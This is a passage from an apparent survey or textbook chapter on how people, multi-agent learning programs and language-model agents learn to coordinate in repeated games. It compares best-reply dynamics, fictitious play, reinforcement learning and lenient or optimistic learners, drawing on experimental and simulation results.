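Pooling people's choices can also mislead. Suppose half of a group best-reply to the last round and half use fictitious play. After A, A, A, B, half of the group choose A. A model with one recall weight for everybody can fit this perfectly with $g\approx0.34$, which makes a player indifferent between A and B, although nobody in the group has that weight. The model then predicts that most people will choose B after A, A, B, B, but half will choose A.

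Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted a belief-learning model to individual players. Fictitious play described some players well, best reply described others, and some were in between. Models that treated all players as the same fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

### A direct comparison in nine experiments

*Fictitious Play* (Boylan and El-Gamal, 1990) compares best-reply dynamics and fictitious play using data from nine earlier experiments. In three of these, by Jack Knott and Gary Miller, pairs of people played a 15-action game ten times. Each game had one pure equilibrium. Both rules lead to it, but fictitious play takes much longer, and people took slightly longer still.

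The other six experiments, by Russell Cooper and colleagues, each had eleven people, who played every other person twice without knowing whom they were facing. The games had three actions. These are the payoffs in experiment 6, with the actions relabelled:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 350, 350 | 350, 250 | 700, 0 |
| **Y** | 250, 350 | 550, 550 | 650, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 700 | 0, 650 | 600, 600 |

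Both players prefer the equilibrium at (Y,Y) to the one at (X,X), but their payoffs differ when they choose different actions. Z is never a best reply. Once people stop choosing it, a best-replier copies the last partner's action. Two partners who chose differently therefore swap actions, and the numbers choosing X and Y stay the same. A fictitious player chooses Y whenever it makes up more than a third of the actions seen so far, which moves the group towards Y. In the experiment, people did move towards Y.

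Boylan and El-Gamal simulated 1,000 groups under each rule for every experiment, giving the simulated players random opening beliefs. They then calculated how likely the real choices were under each rule, allowing for a fixed chance of a random action.

| Experiment | What people did | Better-supported rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knott and Miller's three | Approached the equilibrium slowly | Fictitious play |
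| Cooper's 3 | Moved slowly to X | Best reply |
| Cooper's 4 | Moved faster to X | Depends on the assumed error rate |
| Cooper's 5 | Moved quickly to Y | Fictitious play |
| Cooper's 6 | Moved to Y | Fictitious play |
| Cooper's 7 and 8 | Mostly chose Y | Best reply, but neither rule fits |

When they combined all nine, the probability of fictitious play was very close to one for almost any prior belief. The journal version, *Fictitious Play* (1993), calls fictitious play "impressively more likely" than best reply.

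This result is weaker than it sounds. The method compares how often people chose each action in each round with how often simulated players did, so it doesn't test whether each person replied to what they had seen. It also overstates the amount of evidence by treating every choice as independent, although people in the same group influence one another.

Another possible problem appears in Experiments 7 and 8, where both rules predict that nearly everyone will choose X, because X is the best reply to most randomly drawn beliefs. But a match on Z pays only 500, so (Y,Y) has the highest total payoff. People probably noticed this and expected others to choose Y from the start. Boylan and El-Gamal accept that opening beliefs should depend on the payoffs, but they wanted to test learning without assuming that players had already reasoned their way to an equilibrium.

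### Learning from one's own payoffs

People may also repeat an action simply because it paid well. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combine this with belief learning. In their model, each action $a$ has an attraction $A_a$, and players are more likely to choose actions with higher attractions. After round $t$, a player updates them by

$$A_a^{t}=\frac{\varphi N^{t-1}A_a^{t-1}+w_a^{t}\,u_i(a,a_{-i}^{t})}{N^{t}},\qquad N^{t}=\rho N^{t-1}+1.$$

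The weight $w_a^t$ is 1 for the action the player actually took and $\delta$ for every other action. So $\delta$ measures how much players learn from payoffs they could have had, compared with payoffs they received. The parameter $\varphi$ is a recall weight, and $\rho$ determines whether attractions behave like averages or running totals.

With $\delta=1$ and $\rho=\varphi$, an attraction is the action's expected payoff against beliefs with recall weight $\varphi$, so the model includes both best-reply dynamics and fictitious play, with some randomness in the choice. With $\delta=0$, players learn only from the payoffs they received. This is called reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require them to know the payoffs of other actions.

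Suppose player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B in the game with payoffs 2 and 1. Player 1 receives 0 but would have received 1 from B. A belief learner adds 1 to B's score, a player with $\delta=0.5$ adds 0.5, and a pure reinforcement learner adds nothing, so has no reason to switch.

Camerer and Ho estimated the model on part of three sets of experimental data and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of $\delta$ were generally around 0.5 and those of $\varphi$ between 0.8 and 1, while $\rho$ ranged from 0 to $\varphi$. The model generally did better than belief learning or reinforcement learning alone, though belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

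These values of $\varphi$ imply a fairly long memory. At $\varphi = 0.8$, a round played ten rounds before the latest one still has about 11% of its weight. Players with this recall weight who start mismatched would escape the cycle of swapped actions if one match were worth more than 1.25 times as much as the other.

The estimate of $\delta$ matters less for this kind of game. If mismatches always pay 0 and all scores start at 0, $\delta$ multiplies every score built up while mismatched by the same amount. Players who always choose the higher score therefore make the same choices for any $\delta$ above 0. An experimenter using this game could estimate $\delta$ only from the pattern of people's mistakes.

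These estimates come from models that assume everyone learns the same way throughout the experiment. *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1998) examines how learning differs between people and changes over time.

### People escape the cycle of swapped actions

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, tested best reply in 13 groups of 20 people. Each person had four neighbours on a ring-shaped network. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue at the same time. A person earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their favourite colour, which was red for half the group and blue for the rest. Overall, 96% of choices were best replies to the neighbours' last actions.

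The design encouraged this, because people saw only what their neighbours had done in the last round, and the experimenters didn't tell them the others' payoffs or the shape of the network. The figure also includes many rounds in which neighbours had stopped changing colour, when a fictitious player would usually make the same choice.

In seven groups, each person's neighbours all preferred the other colour. If everybody starts with their favourite and best-replies, they all switch colour in every round and never match a neighbour. In Mäs and Helbing's simulations with a bonus of 1, this cycle lasted all 150 rounds even when the simulated players made occasional mistakes. But all three groups of people with that bonus quickly settled on one colour. The four groups with a bonus of 3 also left the cycle much sooner than the simulations did.

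Fictitious play would not have helped much at first. With a bonus of 1 and everybody starting on their favourite, fictitious players mismatch in each of the first eight rounds and are then all indifferent. But only 78% of people in the experiments started on their favourite, and Mäs and Helbing did not simulate fictitious play. They think people noticed that their neighbours kept switching and stopped expecting them to repeat their last action. Neither learning rule can detect such a pattern.

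In the other six groups, each person had two neighbours with the same favourite colour and two with the other favourite. Everybody choosing their favourite is an equilibrium, and best-replying players who start there stay there. Even so, the three groups with a bonus of 1 all moved to a single colour. Two people choosing the colour they don't favour can be enough to start this, because a neighbour who now sees three reds and one blue does better by choosing red, and the change can spread around the ring. The three groups with a bonus of 3 all stayed with their favourites.

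Log-linear learning favours this outcome. The game's potential is the number of matching pairs of neighbours plus the bonuses of everyone on their favourite colour. With a bonus of 1, the potential is 50 if everyone chooses the same colour and 40 if everyone chooses their favourite. With a bonus of 3, it is 70 if everyone chooses the same colour and 80 if everyone chooses their favourite. The groups with the higher bonus earned a total of 100 per round by staying with their favourites, but they would have earned 110 with a single colour.

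Best reply described behaviour less well in another network experiment. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, compared a random network with one in which a person's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. In simulations, including Dall'Asta's, such clustering helps best-repliers coordinate efficiently, but it didn't help the people in the experiment. Antonioni and colleagues found that people were not simply best-replying to the last round, and their simulations matched the experiment once these used the rule people followed.

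### Mistakes or attempts to persuade

The theory of rare mistakes makes different predictions depending on whether people make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff. Mäs and Helbing found that they did, and that a logit rule with $\lambda=1.5$ fitted the choices well. With this value, a person chooses the worse colour about 18% of the time if it lowers their payoff by 1 and about 1% of the time if it lowers it by 3. In 2016 Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax published a more detailed analysis of the individual choices in these experiments, which also supported the logit rule.

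Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion. Their 240 participants played in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. Each person chose one of two actions and earned more when more of the others chose the same one. The groups contained two types of people who preferred different actions, so payoffs were aligned but not identical. Over 92% of choices were best replies to the last round. As in Mäs and Helbing's experiments, people saw information about that round only, and after round 10 they had just ten seconds to decide.

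Participants were more likely to depart from best reply if they had done so in the previous round. In one of the three games, they departed 53% of the time after a departure and 3% of the time otherwise. Departures were also more common among people who disliked the action that was currently the best reply. In the same game, when the first type's favourite action was the best reply for everyone, the first type departed about 2% of the time and the second type 21%. Some participants said in exit surveys that they had wanted to signal their unhappiness to the others.

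Lim and Neary found that people departed from the best reply less often when it paid more. Departures did not become more common when the alternative paid more, although the logit rule requires this. Lim and Neary point out that their game had 80 payoff levels, while half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six, and that having so few levels makes it harder to measure an effect of cost reliably.

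However, Lim and Neary's design makes the two effects hard to separate. For a person of a given type, the number of others choosing one action determines the payoffs of both actions. The people who disliked the current outcome also had less to lose by departing from it. When everybody chose the first type's favourite action in that game, a person of the first type would lose 0.57 by switching and a person of the second type only 0.33. This smaller loss could explain some of the difference between the types. It explains less well why the same people kept departing round after round, which looks more like a deliberate attempt to change what the others do.

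### Teaching a partner

A player who tries to teach accepts a lower payoff now to change the partner's future choices, which best-repliers and fictitious players never do.

Suppose two players are matched on B in the game with payoffs 2 and 1, and one of them, the teacher, starts choosing A to get the other to switch. If the partner best-replies to the last round, the teacher loses 1 for a single round and then gains 1 in every later round. If the partner uses fictitious play and has already seen 20 rounds of B, the teacher must play A for 11 rounds, earning nothing, to bring its frequency above 1/3. Teaching therefore sacrifices much less payoff when the partner has a short memory, and it may not be worthwhile if the game ends soon.

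Teaching also makes estimates harder to interpret, because a teacher who keeps choosing A while the partner chooses B may look like someone who has a very long memory or makes many mistakes. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) therefore examined whether players' beliefs settle first and their actions follow, or whether some players settle on an action first and pull the others' beliefs towards it. They found that some people did teach, and that play was more likely to converge when teachers were present.

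### Large groups and the minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups whose output depends on the member who does least. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

$$0.60+0.20\times\text{lowest effort in the group}-0.10\times\text{own effort}.$$

Any outcome in which everybody chooses the same effort is an equilibrium. Everybody gets \$1.30 if all choose 7 and \$0.70 if all choose 1, so they agree on which equilibrium is best. But a person who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only \$0.10. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort soon fell to 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

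Both learning rules can produce this difference. A best-replier matches the lowest effort of the others in the last round, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who starts low. For a fictitious player, suppose the only choices are 1 and 7 and each of the others chooses 7 with probability $p$. In a group of $n$, choosing 7 is better if

$$p^{\,n-1}>\tfrac12.$$

$p$ has to be above 0.5 with one partner and above 0.95 with 14 others. As Lim and Neary point out, all the standard learning rules lead to the bad outcome in large groups, so the experiment doesn't show which rule people were using.

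Changing the cost of effort is more informative. A best-replier matches the lowest effort of the others as long as one more unit of effort costs less than the gain from raising the minimum. A higher cost raises a fictitious player's threshold for $p$. In experiments with groups of two and three, people chose lower efforts when effort cost more. This counts against pure best reply, but people who make mistakes less often when those mistakes cost more could behave the same way without remembering more than one round.

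Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, where people know the payoffs but are unsure what others will do. The result might not carry over to identical payoffs, because in this game each person pays for their own effort. The game's potential is the benefit from the lowest effort minus everyone's effort costs, and in groups of three or more it is highest when all choose 1. If the group shared the total cost equally, everyone would have the same payoff, and the potential would be highest when all choose 7. Everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium, but a person who tried a higher effort would bear only a small part of the extra cost.

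### Recent experiments

Two experiments from 2025 identify causes of miscoordination that neither learning rule includes. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) gave people coordination games with varying payoffs. People coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range, apparently because they could then distinguish the games more precisely. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to imprecise perception of the game. Under best-reply dynamics or fictitious play, a player with a given history would choose the same action in a given game regardless of which other games the experimenter might have drawn.

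Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, studied groups whose members shared a goal but had only noisy information about which action was correct. Members exchanged information with their neighbours on a network. Groups in larger networks with fewer local connections were less likely to agree on the correct action, and small clusters of people held on to wrong beliefs, especially when misleading information was unevenly distributed. Unlike players in best-reply dynamics and fictitious play, who know their own payoffs, these participants also had to work out which action was correct.

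## Learning programs that share a reward

Programs follow the learning rule their designer gives them, so nobody has to estimate from their choices how much they remember. The designer needs to know how much computation a rule takes and how good an outcome it reaches. Some programs can calculate the payoff of any combination of actions, while others can learn the payoffs only by acting and observing the reward.

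### The cost of a best reply

Lambert and colleagues split large optimisation problems among players, but finding an exact best reply to the other players' action frequencies can require too much computation. With ten players and ten actions each, it can take ten billion payoff evaluations, each of which may require running a simulation.

In sampled fictitious play, the players draw only $k$ combinations at random, using the frequencies as probabilities. Player $i$ then picks the action with the highest average payoff against the sample:

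$$\bar u(a_i)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}u\bigl(a_i,a_{-i}^{(j)}\bigr).$$

With $k=100$ and ten actions, this takes 1,000 evaluations per player.

Lambert and colleagues prove that the frequencies still approach equilibrium with probability one in games with identical payoffs if the sample size grows fast enough. A player who loses up to $\varepsilon_t$ by replying imperfectly in round $t$ adds at most about $\varepsilon_t/t$ to the sum in the convergence proof. The sum stays finite if $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$ for some $\alpha>0$, so the players can optimise poorly at first if they keep improving. But the sampling error from $k$ samples shrinks only like $1/\sqrt k$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

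Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, objects that the number of samples needed grows without limit and that each player still has to watch every other player. *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games* (2015) proposes a variant that needs less computation, for uses such as traffic routing and radio networks.

### Replying to what the others did together

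Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, avoid the average over combinations altogether. Under joint strategy fictitious play, a player keeps one number for each action, the average payoff it would have earned against what the others actually did in each past round. After round $t$, the player updates the number for action $a$ by

$$V_a^{t}=V_a^{t-1}+\frac1t\Bigl(u_i(a,a_{-i}^{t})-V_a^{t-1}\Bigr),$$

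and then chooses the action with the highest number. The player doesn't need to know who did what, only what each action would have paid.

With two players, this is ordinary fictitious play. With three or more, the rules differ because ordinary fictitious players treat the others' actions as independent. Marden gives an example in which three players all receive the following payoffs:

| | Player 3 on A, player 2 on A | Player 3 on A, player 2 on B | Player 3 on B, player 2 on A | Player 3 on B, player 2 on B |
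|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1 | 0 | −100 | 1 |

If all three start on A, each would gain by switching to B alone, so they all switch and reach (B,B,B), a strict equilibrium with payoff 1. Each has now played A once and B once. Under fictitious play, player 1 therefore assigns probability 1/4 to player 2 choosing A while player 3 chooses B, in which case B yields −100. Player 1 expects −24.5 from B and 0.25 from A, and leaves the equilibrium. But players 2 and 3 have chosen the same action as each other in both rounds. Under the joint rule, player 1 compares an average of 1 for B with −0.5 for A, and stays. Marden proves that players using the joint rule never leave a strict equilibrium after playing it. This holds for ordinary fictitious play only with two players.

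Marden adds inertia, so that a player whose last action is still a best reply repeats it, and any other player switches only with some probability. With this rule, the players' actions settle on a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game with an ordinal potential and no ties. The theorem covers players with full recall, which Swenson and colleagues' proof about inertia does not.

With full recall, the players cannot count on repeating a combination often enough to outweigh the whole past. Marden's proof shows that, however long the game has lasted, they need only enough repeats to outweigh the rounds since a player's current action was last a best reply. Suppose that was ten rounds ago. The action was a best reply to the history up to then, so only the last ten rounds can have made another action better. If everybody repeats the current combination for a large enough multiple of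 ten rounds, the repeats outweigh those ten rounds. If the player then switches, the new action does at least as well against the others' current actions as the old one.

Marden simulated 100 drivers who each chose among ten parallel roads every day. The delay on each road rose with the number of cars. The drivers had inertia 0.5 and a recall weight of 0.97. Within 200 days, the traffic on each road had stabilised and the delays were roughly equal. Under ordinary fictitious play, each driver would have had to average over $10^{99}$ combinations of the others' choices.

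Drivers who each minimise their own delay need not minimise the total. Marden corrects this with a toll. If $k$ drivers use a road and each has a delay of $c(k)$, the last one to join raises the total delay by

$$k\,c(k)-(k-1)\,c(k-1)=c(k)+(k-1)\bigl[c(k)-c(k-1)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the driver's own delay, and the second is the delay the driver adds for everybody else. With a toll equal to the second term, a driver who changes roads bears the full change in total delay. The negative of the total delay is then a potential for the game, although the drivers still pay different amounts. In the simulation, the drivers settled on the lowest possible total delay.

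Inertia also matters in practice. *A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* (2014) has agents choose where to take measurements so that together they learn as much as possible. The agents often cycled when they replied to one another's last choices, so the paper uses joint strategy fictitious play with inertia instead.

### Learning the payoffs as well

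A driver in Marden's simulation knows what the other roads would have cost. Many programs see only the reward for what they did. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, study how such programs learn to coordinate when they share a reward, using a simple form of Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate $Q$ of what an action is worth and, after receiving reward $r$, changes it by

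$$Q\leftarrow Q+\lambda(r-Q),$$

where the learning rate $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

Claus and Boutilier distinguish two ways to apply this rule. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions and treats the other players as part of the environment. A joint-action learner sees what the others did and keeps an estimate for each combination of actions. It also tracks the others' empirical frequencies, as in fictitious play, and values its own action $a_i$ at

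$$EV(a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}Q(a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}f_j(a_j).$$

Once its estimates are accurate, a joint-action learner is a fictitious player with some random exploration. In the experiments, both kinds of learner explored using the formula from smooth fictitious play, with a temperature that fell over time.

Joint-action learners have much more information than independent learners, but it helped them surprisingly little. In a game that pays 10 for any match and 0 otherwise, both kinds coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners were only slightly ahead over 100 trials. Claus and Boutilier attribute this to the way a joint-action learner averages its detailed estimates before it chooses. If the partner picks each action half of the time, a joint-action learner estimates 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, then averages these to 5 for each of its actions, the same value an independent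 learner estimates.

### The penalty game and the climbing game

Averaging does more harm when a failed attempt at the best outcome is expensive. In the penalty game, both players receive these payoffs, where $k$ is zero or negative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, A and C are each worth $(10+k)/3$ and B is worth 2/3, so B looks best if $k$ is below −8. If both players start with B, they get 2 and neither gains by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to −100 and found that the learners became less likely to reach a payoff of 10 as the penalty grew.

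In the climbing game, the payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pure equilibria are (A,A), which pays 11, and (B,B), which pays 7. Suppose the players know the payoffs and use fictitious play, and each starts as if the other had already chosen every action once. The average payoffs against these beliefs are:

| | A | B | C |
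|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| **Player 2** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

Both players choose C. While player 2 stays on C, player 1 would get 6 from B instead of 5, but the −30 in player 1's opening beliefs puts B's total score 22 points behind. B catches up by one point per round, and player 1 switches after 23 rounds. Player 2 would now get 7 from B instead of 6, but B's total score for player 2 is 149 points behind, so player 2 switches after another 150 rounds.

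| Rounds | Actions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | (C,C) | 5 |
| 24–173 | (B,C) | 6 |
| From 174 | (B,B) | 7 |

The players' shared payoff rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and stays there. They don't reach 11 because a player who chooses A while the other chooses B receives −30. If the partner chooses only A and B, player 1 prefers A only when the partner chooses it at least 73% of the time. For player 2, the threshold is 77%.

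Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners took the same three steps in a run of 2,500 rounds. After the first player moved to B, the second took a long time to follow, because the new rounds had to outweigh everything it had seen before. Early trials suggested that basing the learners' beliefs on a limited number of past rounds helped considerably in practice. As on the spiral, forgetting lets the players reach the same outcome in fewer rounds.

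Claus and Boutilier also argue that both kinds of learner reach some pure equilibrium with probability approaching one if they keep trying every action but explore less and less. But each remaining switch takes longer as exploration fades, so Claus and Boutilier doubt that the guarantee is very useful in complicated games.

### Judging an action by its best result

A joint-action learner can do better by valuing each action at the reward it would give if the partner chose the best match for it. In the climbing game, A is then worth 11 and B is worth 7, so both players choose A. But in the penalty game, A and C are both worth 10. Players who choose between them at random get the penalty half the time, and they never learn to avoid it because their values don't depend on what the partner usually does.

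Claus and Boutilier tested three versions of this idea in the penalty game with $k=-10$. Purely optimistic learners did badly, for the reason above. Other learners multiplied the best payoff by the probability that the partner would choose the matching action, and these reached a payoff of 10 every time. Learners who valued each action halfway between its best payoff and its expected payoff also reached 10 every time, and they earned more while learning. Learners with ordinary exploration sometimes ended up with 10 and sometimes with 2. These preliminary experiments used a single game, but they show that learners need to combine optimism about payoffs with some realism about what the partner will do.

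Independent learners don't see their partner's actions, so they cannot choose the best reply to them. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes their problem as relative overgeneralisation, in which players prefer an action that does fairly well with any partner to one that does best with the right partner. Early in learning, the partner is mostly exploring, so a low reward may reflect the partner's mistake. Three remedies give less weight to low rewards.

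Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced an optimistic learner in 2000 as distributed Q-learning. It never lowers its estimate of an action's reward, so in a game without noise, each estimate rises to the best reward the action has earned. The learner also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate. When several combinations are equally good, the players therefore stay with the first one they find, which solves the problem in the penalty game.

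A hysteretic learner lowers its estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. Suppose it uses a rate of 0.1 for good news and 0.01 for bad news, and its partner in the climbing game chooses at random. The estimate for A settles around the value at which the upward and downward steps balance:

$$0.1\,(11-Q)=0.01\,\bigl[(Q+30)+(Q-0)\bigr],$$

which gives $Q\approx6.7$. The same calculation for player 1 gives 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so A now looks best.

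A lenient learner starts out almost fully optimistic and ends up averaging. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature $T$, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the player uses the action. The learner always accepts a reward that would raise its estimate. It accepts one that would lower it with probability

$$1-e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where a higher $\theta$ makes the learner lenient for longer. With $\theta=1$, this probability is 2% at first, 22% after 500 uses of the action and 95% after 1,000.

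### What optimism costs when rewards are noisy

An optimistic learner can't tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Wei and Luke tested the learners in a version of the climbing game in which every reward is a coin flip between two amounts, with the same averages as before. The combination (A,A) pays 10 or 12, for instance, and (B,B) pays 14 or 0. These are the values that player 1 would give the three actions if the partner chose at random:

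| Rule | A, B, C without noise | A, B, C with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 |
| Hysteretic, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | 6.7, 4.8, 4.2 | 7.0, 8.3, 6.7 |
| Optimistic | 11, 7, 5 | 12, 14, 10 |

With noise, both the hysteretic and the optimistic learner favor B because it sometimes gives a reward of 14. The hysteretic learner gives little weight to the rounds in which B gave 0, and the optimistic learner gives them none.

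Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each game, with 15,000 rounds per run. The table gives the share of runs in which the players learned to choose (A,A):

| Rule | No noise | Noise at (B,B) only | Noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

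Leniency works best overall, but Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game. They set $\theta$ to ten million without noise, which makes the lenient learner nearly identical to the optimistic one, and to 10 with noise everywhere. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the rewards are might choose a worse value. Lenient learners also take longer to settle than most of the others. In the penalty game with $k=-10$, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 9,997 of 10,000 runs after tuning, so a moderate penalty doesn't always require a special method.

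How well leniency works also depends on the partner. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an optimistic one in the climbing game without noise, the pair found (A,A) in 9,933 runs. When the partner was an ordinary Q-learner, the pair found it in only 27. The partners used default settings, which may have made the results worse, but the second pairing would probably fail anyway, because a lenient player that keeps trying A cannot earn 11 if its partner has already learned to avoid A.

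### Guarantees of the best outcome

Joint-action learners who know that they share a reward can in principle avoid all this. Each eventually learns the whole payoff table, and if one combination is best, they can all choose their part of it without forming any beliefs. They only need to coordinate if several combinations tie for best. They can then treat those combinations as matches worth 1 and all others as worth 0, and settle on one using a rule with inertia or random sampling. Wei and Luke mention OAL, a method that Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2002, which is guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium in such games.

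Players who see only their own rewards can also find the best outcome, but it may take them much longer. Under the rule by Marden and colleagues described earlier, players experiment occasionally and return to whichever action has earned the highest reward so far. Suppose two players are on (B,B) in the climbing game, and each experiments in one round out of ten by picking one of the three actions at random. They try (A,A) together with probability $(1/30)^2$, so the wait is about 900 rounds. If ten players all had to change at once, the wait would be about $30^{10}$ rounds, or 590 trillion. Noise would cause trouble here too, because a chance reward of 14 at (B,B) would exceed anything the players could earn at (A,A).

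### Games in which the situation changes

So far the players have faced the same payoffs in every round. A stochastic game has several states, and the players' actions affect both the current reward and the next state. Robots carrying a table together, for example, have to consider where each step will leave them.

In a game with several states, an action can look bad because of what happens later. In one of Wei and Luke's games, two players each choose A, B or C in the first state and earn nothing there, but their choices determine what they can earn next. They can earn 5 after (A,A), 4 after (C,C), and 3 after any other combination of B and C. If only one of them chooses A, they earn nothing afterwards. Against a random partner, A leads to an average of 1.7, B to 2 and C to 2.3, so players who judge actions by their average reward tend to avoid A. Ordinary Q-learners found a best course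 of play in 34% of runs, while optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners found one in every run.

Random transitions mislead optimistic learners in the same way as noisy rewards. In another of the games, (A,A) leads 50% of the time to a state worth 10, compared with 40% for (C,C) and 30% for other combinations of B and C. All three actions sometimes lead to 10, so an optimistic learner cannot tell which is most reliable. It succeeded in 23% of runs, compared with 27% for hysteretic learning, 53% for ordinary Q-learning and 73% for lenient learning.

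Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, extend fictitious play to stochastic games by combining it with a form of Q-learning. The players keep separate frequencies for each state and an estimate $v_s$ of what it is worth to be in state $s$. In state $s$, they act as if they were playing a one-round game in which combination $a$ pays

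$$(1-\gamma)\,r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}.$$

Here $r_s(a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the players value the future. Each player best-replies to the others' frequencies in that state, and the players gradually update the values $v_s$. With $\gamma=0.5$, a combination that gives a reward of 2 now and leads to a state worth 3 scores 2.5, while one that gives no reward now but leads to a state worth 10 scores 5.

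Baudin and Laraki prove that when all players receive the same rewards, play under this procedure converges to the set of stationary Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state. Monderer and Shapley's proof does not apply directly because it relies on the shared payoff being linear in each player's own frequencies. The payoff in a stochastic game isn't linear, since a player who changes strategy in one state also changes how often the players visit the others. But the payoff in the one-round games is linear as long as the values $v_s$ stay fixed, and the procedure uses this. Unlike some earlier methods for zero-sum games, the procedure also lets players learn the others' actions and the values of the states at the same speed.

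The theorem assumes that, whatever the players do, they can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise they might stop visiting a state before they had learned how to act in it. Baudin and Laraki analyse a version in which the players must also know the rewards and transition probabilities, but they say it is easy to modify for players who don't. The equilibrium need not be the best one. For example, the climbing game is a stochastic game with a single state, and (B,B) is one of its stationary equilibria.

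### Games with several moves: a 2025 result

In an extensive-form game, players move in sequence and may not see everything the others have done. Castiglione and Arslan's theorem about beliefs, described earlier, covers such games only if the possible gain at a decision point doesn't grow while play doesn't reach it. In the same 2025 paper, they show that this condition is unnecessary if players have inertia and fading memory. If all players receive the same payoff, no two outcomes give the same payoff, and there are no chance moves, these players eventually repeat a single sequence of moves forever with probability one. Their beliefs converge to an equilibrium that produces this sequence.

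The proof must address a difficulty that does not arise when everyone moves at once. Suppose the players have repeated one sequence of moves until they are almost certain of it, and then one player deviates. The deviation may lead to decision points that the players haven't reached for a long time, or ever. The deviating player's beliefs about what happens there may be wrong, so the shared payoff can fall. Castiglione and Arslan show that the payoff must rise unless the deviation leads to an outcome that is new in the chain of deviations. There are finitely many outcomes, so the players eventually run out of new ones, and after that the payoff can rise only finitely many times.

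The final sequence may still be poor. In the earlier example where player 1 can stop or let player 2 choose, player 1 may stop in every round because of a wrong belief about player 2. Fading memory does not help, because players update a belief about a decision point only when play reaches it.

The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long the players take to settle. It shows that from any round they have a fixed minimum chance of following a path that leads them to settle permanently. In this example, with inertia 1/2 and a weight of one tenth on each new observation, the formula puts that minimum at about $10^{-181}$, although the game has only three outcomes.

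Other work from 2025 and 2026, described earlier, found short waits for simultaneous best reply in random three-player games and exponentially long waits for multiplicative weights on the spiral. The long waits occur even though the programs learn the reward each action would have given in every round, which is more information than an independent learner gets.

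## Language-model agents in repeated coordination games

Agents built on large language models can learn to coordinate from a history of play, but the evidence does not show that they follow best-reply dynamics or fictitious play without being told to. After failing to match a partner, they usually switch to the partner's action, as a best-replier would. Yet whole populations of them agree on a single action, which pure best-repliers could not do. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, the models followed one of the two rules only because the researchers instructed them to.

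### Learning while the model stays fixed

Unlike the reinforcement learners in the last section, which update stored estimates after each reward, a language model keeps the same weights while it plays. After each round, the experimenter adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. Researchers call this in-context learning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis in the field from learning during training towards in-context learning.

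A language-model agent learns in the same sense as an agent that uses best reply or fictitious play. Each follows a fixed procedure for turning a history into an action, and only the history changes from round to round. If the experimenter deletes the history, the language-model agent is in the same state as at round 1.

As with people, experimenters can tell which rule an agent follows only from its choices after histories where the rules predict different actions. They can produce such histories more easily with models. Because a model doesn't remember earlier trials, they can show it the same invented history thousands of times and count its choices.

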